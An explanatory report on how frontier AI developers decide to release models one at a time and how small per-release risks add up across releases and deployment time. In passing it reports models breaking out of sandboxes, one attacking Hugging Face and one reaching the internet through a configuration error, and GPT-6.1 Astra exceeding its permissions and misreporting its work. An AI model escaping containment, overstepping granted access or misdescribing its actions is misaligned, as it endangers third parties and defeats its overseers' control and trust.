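# How AI developers accept risk when they release models one at a time

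## What a release decision is and what it means to accept a risk

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new models several times a year. Before each release, the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is small enough to go ahead. It usually judges one model at a time, but the public bears the combined risk from all the released models for as long as people use them. A developer may therefore judge each of ten releases acceptable and still impose a total risk that it would have rejected had it considered all ten together.

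Nobody has settled whether AI developers are in that position. Psychologists have seen a similar pattern in people who face a series of gambles, and they call judging each choice by itself "narrow bracketing." The direct evidence about AI developers is mostly what the companies publish about their own decisions, and readers need to know a few terms to understand it.

### The terms of the decision

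A release decision is a developer's choice to deploy a model, deploy it with limits, delay it or withhold it. OpenAI made two such decisions about its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It chose to delay the model and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), would expand its testing and slow down development until it had the right safeguards. In September it released Astra, with limits on who could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

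Staged deployment means giving a model to successively wider groups, with a decision before each step. The groups might be researchers in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), then the developer's staff, then selected customers, then the public. With Astra, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to a wider group of defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the U.S. government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme.

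Risk acceptance is the decision to proceed despite the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI accepted such a risk when it released a model that it said could help attackers as well as defenders. Risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer or regulator says it will accept, ideally expressed as the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from older industries. In U.S. aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

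AI developers rarely state a tolerance in that form. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often set their tolerances implicitly, through policies and practices. Developers usually rely instead on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra, the model reached this level because it can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them. It needs suitable tools and access to do this, but not step-by-step human direction.

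Thresholds of this kind appear in a developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's safety tests and the developer's conclusions. For instance, OpenAI promised to include the details of Astra's safety and security testing in a system card at launch.

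A threshold is a weaker tool than a tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it uses ability as a proxy for risk and often leaves out the circumstances that turn ability into harm, such as who wants to attack whom. It also lacks a unit of exposure. A regulator can multiply a limit per flight-hour by the hours an airline flies to estimate the likely harm across the whole fleet. Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold, or that five models in a row have stayed below it, does not allow a similar calculation. People outside the company also do not routinely check its judgement. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for validating developers' risk acceptance before release.

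### Absolute, marginal and cumulative risk

When a developer calls a risk small, it may mean any of three quantities. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses after safeguards, regardless of what other models exist, such as the chance that somebody uses it to shut down a hospital's computers within a year. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI, the developer's last model or competitors' models. If the baseline is the models already on sale, the marginal risk in the hospital example is how much the new model raises the chance of that attack. Cumulative risk is the probability that a harm happens at least once over a series of releases or a period of deployment. If ten releases each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent.

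A new model may add almost nothing to the risk from its predecessor and still be dangerous in absolute terms, because the predecessor was dangerous too. Keeping the marginal risk of every release low also does not by itself limit the cumulative risk.

### Three meanings of "evaluation window"

An evaluation window is the stretch of time or use over which a developer tests, observes or adds up risk before a decision. Those three activities have different windows, and writers on AI safety do not always say which they mean.

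Testing time is the period before release when the developer's staff and outside testers probe the model and the public has no access to it. OpenAI's expansion of safety testing for Astra in August 2026 applied to this period.

A trial period begins once some people are using the model and ends when the developer widens access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one inside the company. Staff had limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for long stretches, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. How long such a period should last is unsettled, and few works discuss it. One that does, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), reports that staged releases have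 no standard time frame and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

The deployment period is the time over which the risk adds up. It appears in proposals for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers want a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level throughout a "deployment window". Aviation and nuclear power also measure risk over operating time, using the flight-hour and the plant-year.

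Confusing these windows can lead a developer to misjudge the risk it accepts. If a developer watches a model for three months, sees nothing go wrong, and then offers it for three years, the risk it accepts is the risk over those three years. The trial period is also part of the deployment period. People are already using the model, so testing it this way involves some exposure to the harm the developer is looking for.

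### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-documented early example of release in steps. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that can write text because it has been trained to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications*, posted on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would withhold this version and release a much smaller one instead. It feared that people would use the largest version to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

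In its February post, OpenAI promised further discussion in six months but did not promise a series of releases. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance in May and adopted what it called a "staged release". Each stage introduced a larger version of the model, whereas staged deployment today usually means giving access to progressively wider groups of users. Versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters came out in February, May and August, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) dates the full model to 5 November.

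OpenAI used the roughly three months between releases to gather evidence. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they wanted findings from the smaller models to inform how they handled the larger ones, and wanted to give researchers and the public time to adapt. Four outside institutions studied how readers respond to the model's text, how extremists might use it, what biases it has and whether software can detect its output. OpenAI also monitored public forums, where it found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this method is weak because well-resourced groups, such as those that work for states, are the most likely to misuse a model seriously and the hardest to observe.

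OpenAI described the steps as conditional. In August it wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Some of the findings were unwelcome. In one group of readers at that time, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. By November researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

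Yet in November, OpenAI wrote that a related result from the same Cornell partners made it "more inclined" to release the full GPT-2 model. Readers had scored the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, giving 6.07 to the 355-million version, 6.72 to the 774-million version and 6.91 to the full model. OpenAI's reason was that the increase over the 774-million version seemed low. It was now looking at how much more convincing the text had become since the previous version, whereas in August it had looked at how convincing the text was. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version released in May, an increase more than four times as large.

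This shows a developer judging a release by how much it differs from the previous one, though the developer also considered other factors and a credibility score does not measure harm.

### Learning from use, or dividing the risk

OpenAI has since made release in steps a general doctrine, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves the safeguards for the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this doctrine on the view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, will arrive through a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, each system offers lessons for the next, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". On an older view, artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden jump, and experience with weaker systems would teach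 little. The post treats the original decision to withhold GPT-2 as a product of that older view and an instance of "outsized caution".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed that history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as replying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally, sharing lessons at each step, and that this approach did not depend on expecting sudden jumps. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he read the post as implying that a developer should keep releasing unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Such a rule would be especially loose for a series of releases, since if the danger grows in small steps, there may never be overwhelming evidence against any one release.

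Other critics in Nolan's article questioned whether developers can learn this way. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. His condition is reasonable, because experience with one model applies best to a similar model, but the added risk is also easiest to dismiss when the models are similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them.

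The value of a staged release also depends on who observes it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, recommends independent audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral board choose who receives early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. If they withhold those results, others learn less about the model than the length of the trial period suggests.

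The case for iteration also applies to the safety frameworks themselves. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades, and that companies do better to publish rough commitments now and revise them than to wait. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) The argument is strong because the likely alternative to a rough framework in 2024 was no framework. But if a developer revises its standard between releases, there is no fixed risk tolerance against which to judge the series as a whole.

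In an earlier statement, OpenAI said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. A developer that considers only its latest release could miss such a shift.

The GPT-2 record fits both accounts. OpenAI declined to release the 1.5-billion-parameter model in February 2019 and released it in November. By then it had nine months of monitoring and the work of its partners, and other developers had released larger models, so it had good reasons to change its mind. But one of its reasons came from its earlier releases, each of which had made it seem less worthwhile to withhold the largest model. Solaiman and colleagues argued that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, and a motivated group could reproduce the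 rest.

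## How a developer decides whether to release one model

OpenAI had no safety framework when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The frameworks name who makes the final decision and leave much of it to the judgement of a few executives. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model over a concern for which its framework had no threshold.

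### Anthropic

Anthropic makes release decisions under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest known version. It was the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic's page of policy changes (2026) gives the dates of the other four as 24 February (version 3.0, a complete rewrite), 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Most of the later changes were small, but checking a decision against the policy requires knowing which version applied at the time.

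Anthropic's staff, and sometimes outside groups, first test what a model can do and how it behaves. Staff run most of these tests. They then describe the safeguards and how well they work. They consider the test results and safeguards against a set of threat models, which are specific accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

The policy has four capability thresholds. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher one applies to models that could replace the few world-leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. The other two cover AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and systems that could automate or dramatically speed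 up important research, including AI research.

Developers can find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic has since revised the definition of this threshold twice, and concedes that it has been difficult to apply.

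Crossing a threshold does not settle whether Anthropic may release the model. For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. For the threshold on helping people with basic training to make weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include programs that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

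Finally, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain. It accepts risk at this step, and the policy sets no maximum probability of harm. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

Anthropic's experts draft the risk assessment, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment that depends on it can go ahead. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions. The two must promptly tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, about their decision, normally after they have approved the assessment. The board and the trust have to approve the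 assessment themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' models.

Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the assessment omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so their comments may arrive after the decision. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. Inside the company, at least 200 employees receive the full text and can check the reasoning, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

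Anthropic's policy does not list the possible outcomes of a decision. The original version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

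Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model. If the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, its policy also requires an analysis of the new model's risks. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its deployed models.

### OpenAI

OpenAI relies more on thresholds and gives a committee a formal role. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists three kinds of dangerous ability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up routes that nobody has had before. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, because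 it could do severe harm while only OpenAI's staff are using it.

OpenAI's staff put the evidence into two documents. A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how well they have performed in tests. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company. The group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which may be to deploy the model, test it further or strengthen its protections.

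OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can reject the group's recommendation, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability).

The standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Someone has to decide how much is sufficient, as with Anthropic's weighing of risks and benefits. Unless the developer first states how small the risk must be, nobody could use a record of accidents to show that the developer was wrong to consider it sufficiently small.

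OpenAI also has to make these judgements more often than it once did. It said in 2025 that it could now improve models without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up with more frequent updates. It built automated tests for this purpose and kept slower expert reviews to check that the automated tests measured the right things. This is a sensible approach, but when small updates follow each other quickly, decisions about releasing them will depend heavily on the automated tests.

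#### A review between stages

OpenAI made its procedure stricter after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

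During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox. It does not yet know whether it can trust the model to behave as intended, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It cuts training systems off from the live internet and tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The barriers have failed at least once since July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, recounts that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

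In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so containment offers less protection. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's own behaviour, on limits built into the surrounding system and on live monitoring for signs that the model is leaking data or getting around restrictions. External deployment makes the model available to people and organisations outside the company.

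At each review, OpenAI considers whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. A model that passed a review for use in a sealed sandbox may therefore fail a later one for reading a company's email.

The November post is less definite than the 2025 framework about who signs off. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that the board committee may oversee them. The 2025 framework gives the advisory group a set role in deciding whether to deploy a model that has reached a threshold. The new reviews happen more often and begin earlier, and a committee of senior people would find it hard to take part in all of them.

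#### Whether the framework has been rewritten

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would update the Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the new version would cover safeguards in both training and deployment and take better account of the settings in which models operate. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by mid-November. When OpenAI classified Astra on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 announcement as its standard, and on 10 November the latest posts on its *Safety* news page were about other matters. OpenAI could still have published the new version elsewhere.

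OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only training, so they do not change the standard for release.

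According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Whether the team still exists matters for release decisions because what the advisory group knows is limited by what the people who prepare its evidence know.

OpenAI has let more outsiders see that evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which assess AI systems. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will examine behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors can see material such as training data and source code,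 and OpenAI has promised public reports. OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

### Google DeepMind and the European Code of Practice

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's. The September 2025 version sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. The company tests its models for early warning signs that they are approaching a threshold. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before the model's public launch. The standard is again that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

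All of these rules are the companies' own, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also sets rules for how a developer decides that a risk is acceptable. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system.

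A developer that signs must define tiers for each of these risks in advance and base them on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as an estimate of the probability of harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities, models may improve after testing, and people may find ways around the safeguards.

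The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or taking it off the market. It must then reassess the risks before going ahead.

The Code is stricter about procedure than the companies' frameworks, but it sets no official limit on risk. The developer chooses the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, then has to justify those choices to the EU's AI Office. This still has some value because a company that has written down its criteria in advance will find it harder to quietly relax them for a model it wants to sell.

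OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar California law (OpenAI, 2026). It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so it presents this existing procedure as already largely satisfying the European rules.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. In tests, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with access to the model could have used such flaws to break into computers around the world.

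Anthropic released the model only to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. It said it wanted to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before models with similar abilities became widespread. It also wanted better safeguards before it offered models of this strength to everyone.

Version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect five days earlier, but Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the policy was not the reason for the restriction. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.4 still has none. The company's leaders restricted the model on their own judgement because of the danger of cyberattacks, which the policy did not require them to measure.

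The case shows that a developer can be more cautious than its policy requires. It also means that no one could have predicted from the policy that Anthropic would restrict this model, and no one can tell from it when Anthropic would have to restrict a similar one.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar danger with Astra in August 2026, but it had a threshold for that danger, called Critical. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, a Critical model must be able to find and exploit new security flaws, and also to plan and carry out a detailed attack of a new kind with little or no human help.

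On 7 August, when it had only preliminary evidence from internal tests, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. Much of that work was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code. Staff had to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing power for the work it covered.

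By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and declared Astra its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Company officials told reporters that Astra could spot more security flaws than OpenAI's most advanced public model at the time, while using less computing power.

The framework allowed the release of such a model if safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI judged that it could provide them. Besides limiting who could use the strongest cyber functions, it trained Astra to be less likely to help with harmful cyber requests, and planned to watch for signs that the model had broken through its safeguards. OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese warned that the extra security might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

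In this case the threshold worked as OpenAI had designed it to, triggering stronger controls inside the company more than three weeks before OpenAI had settled whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI's leaders still had to decide whether the risk left after safeguards was too high, because the threshold could not be used to determine that.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying reliably within the scope of its task and its permissions, or for how it reported to users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

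Jain described a trade-off between OpenAI's desire to keep a model within scope and its desire to avoid "laziness", by which Jain meant giving up on a task when the model runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The two goals can conflict because an obstacle may be a technical fault that the user would like the model to get past, or it may be a deliberate restriction. If a user asks an agent to collect figures from a database and the agent is denied access, a persistent agent might find another public source for the figures, but it might also look for somebody else's password. Training that rewards a model for finishing the task can encourage both.

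Jain had described the same problem weeks earlier, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wanted its models to "know your bounds", but deciding where those bounds were could be complicated. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI decided that the model's greater persistence did not make up for its failure to respect limits.

OpenAI applied an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", where alignment means that a system behaves as people intend. This differs from a High or Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists related dangers, such as undermining safeguards, as subjects for research but sets no thresholds for them. OpenAI has not given a figure for how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions or what rate would have been acceptable, so outsiders cannot apply the same bar to the next model.

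The decision is still good evidence that a developer can review a single model and refuse to release it, even when the model improves on its predecessors in a way that customers would value. It is weaker evidence of how much risk OpenAI will tolerate, because a model that oversteps its permissions and misdescribes its work is also a poor product, and a company might hold it back for that reason alone. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards, so it may still release the model later.

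### One model, a group or a period

Each OpenAI decision covers one model at one stage. OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra for release, turned down GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month later, and introduced another model, GPT-6 Cyber, in early November. Google DeepMind also judges one model at a time, using a safety case for each critical capability level the model has reached. The European Code requires a broader judgement of all systemic risks together, but still for one model.

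Anthropic approves deployments and publishes system cards model by model, but its Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed as of a given date. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. Its policy's recommendations for the industry would go further by letting a developer write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. A shared analysis could make the models' combined risk easier to see, but it could also let a developer release a new model based on an argument about older ones.

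The Risk Report comes closest to accounting for the risk that earlier releases have already added, because it must include an overall assessment of risk. But Anthropic can release a model before the next report is due. Between reports, the policy requires a further risk analysis of a new public model only if the model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed, and an analysis in a system card counts. Several small improvements could each fall below that threshold, and their combined effect might go unexamined until the next report, up to six months later.

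If Anthropic began using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must also discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable given what the company has learned since. This review could reveal a mistake, but it does not add up the risk from the decisions that seemed reasonable.

OpenAI uses its earlier releases mainly as evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "insights from other deployed models" and monitoring after release among the inputs to a risk assessment. If users found a way around Astra's safeguards, for example, OpenAI could test the next model for the same weakness. But its reviewers' job is to judge whether the protections are sufficient for each model's capabilities and access. They could reach the same judgment about a tenth model as about the first, however much risk the previous nine had added.

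## How small risks add up over a deployment period

Ten independent releases that each carry a 1 per cent risk have a cumulative risk of nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the same method works for any figures.

It is easiest to begin with the chance that nothing goes wrong. The first model causes no catastrophe with a probability of 0.99. The first two both cause none with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. For all ten, the figure is 0.99 to the power of ten, or 0.904. The remaining 0.096 is the probability of at least one catastrophe. In general,

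P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

P is the cumulative risk, n is the number of releases, and pᵢ is the probability that release i causes a catastrophe if no earlier release did. Multiplying the terms in brackets gives the probability that no release causes a catastrophe, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that at least one does.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse. If it will accept a total risk of at most 5 per cent from ten equally risky releases, it can allow each of them only about 0.51 per cent. Ten releases that each just pass a 1 per cent limit would together carry almost twice the risk the developer meant to accept.

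Each pᵢ combines several risks, since one model can be dangerous in several ways. Ziosi and colleagues found that, under their frameworks, developers mostly accept each type of risk separately, often without explicit criteria for accepting all of them together. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through biological weapons, another 1 per cent through cyberattacks and another 1 per cent through loss of control, its pᵢ is about 3 per cent. Ten such models would have a cumulative risk of about 26 per cent.

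### What changes the total

The 9.6 per cent figure depends on the ten risks being equal and independent. Other assumptions give very different totals, even if the first release still carries a risk of about 1 per cent.

| Ten releases | Risk of the tenth release | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 1% | 9.6% |
| One cause shared by all | 0% | 1% |
| Half the risk shared, half separate | 0.5% | 5.4% |
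| Each a fifth less risky than the last | 0.13% | 4.4% |
| Each a fifth more risky than the last | 5.2% | 23.2% |

A fully shared cause might be a flaw in a training method that the developer used for all ten models. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the flaw exists, and that if it does, the first release will cause a catastrophe. If the first release goes well, the developer knows there is no flaw, and the other nine releases add no risk. Developers often reuse methods and safeguards from one model in the next, so their releases probably share some causes of failure.

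A run of safe releases is less reassuring if the models share a flaw that can stay hidden. The flaw might do no harm until a model reaches a certain level of ability, in which case nine safe releases would not show that the tenth is safe. A shared flaw also makes failures more likely to happen together. If ten models each have a 1 per cent chance of helping someone shut down a hospital, the average number of shutdowns is 0.1 whether or not the models share a flaw. If the flaws are independent and any shutdowns happen, there will probably be only one, but a flaw that affects every model could lead to ten. The developer also could not protect its users from a flaw in every model by moving them back to an older one.

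Learning can make later releases safer. In the falling series in the table, the developer learns enough from each release to cut the risk of the next by a fifth. Even if it went on releasing models forever, the cumulative risk would stay below 4.9 per cent. If the risk per release stayed constant, however small, the cumulative risk would approach 100 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that the same condition applies to civilisation as a whole, which can survive in the long term only if the danger eventually falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all future time to be finite.

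Growing capability, by contrast, increases the risk. In the rising series, each model can do more damage than the last and the safeguards do not keep up, so the tenth release alone carries more risk than the 5 per cent the developer was willing to accept from all ten.

A developer may find it hard to tell early on whether its risk per release is falling or rising. After three releases, the cumulative risk is 2.4 per cent in the falling series and 3.6 per cent in the rising one, so in both cases the developer would most likely have seen no catastrophe. Tests before release can give some information about each pᵢ, but they would have to distinguish between very small probabilities.

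### Risk from each advance and risk from time in use

The formula treats a release as a single event, but a model stays in use for months or years. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the distinction between step risk, which comes with an advance to a new technology, and state risk, which continues for as long as people live with a dangerous technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk. It notes that a step risk does not accumulate over time because there is only one risky event. But a developer that releases ten models takes ten steps, and the risks of those steps add up.

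AI models carry both kinds of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) explains that training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however quickly the developer does it. Once the model is in use, people have repeated opportunities to misuse it, and it has repeated opportunities to act against its developer's intentions.

Economists combine risks over time by using a hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives if it has not happened yet. Hazards can be added, and if their sum over a period is H, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

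Suppose that each of ten releases carries a one-off hazard of 0.5 per cent, and that each model then adds 0.05 per cent for every month it stays in use. If the developer withdraws each model after three months, the cumulative risk is 6.3 per cent. If it keeps each model in use for a year, the risk is 10.4 per cent, and for three years it is 20.5 per cent. The release decisions are the same in all three cases, and only the withdrawal dates differ. (The example assumes that every model keeps its own users. If people simply switch from the old model to the new one, the risk grows more slowly.)

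Approving a model only for a fixed period is one way to control the risk that builds up over its time in use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes this, and gives 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the deployment window. The safety case must cover all the AI systems the developer wants to deploy, together with the people and software that keep them safe, and extending the window requires a new assessment. Risk still accumulates across renewals, so ten consecutive windows at 0.1 per cent each carry a total risk of just under 1 per cent.

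### More frequent releases

A limit on the risk of each release does not limit the total risk per year, because the developer can release more often. The pace has already increased. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models by their combined performance on more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ranking for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

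If each new leading model carried a 1 per cent risk, releasing one a year would mean a yearly risk of 1 per cent, while releasing one every seven weeks would raise it to about 7.2 per cent. To keep the yearly risk at 1 per cent at that rate, a regulator would have to lower the limit for each release to about 0.14 per cent.

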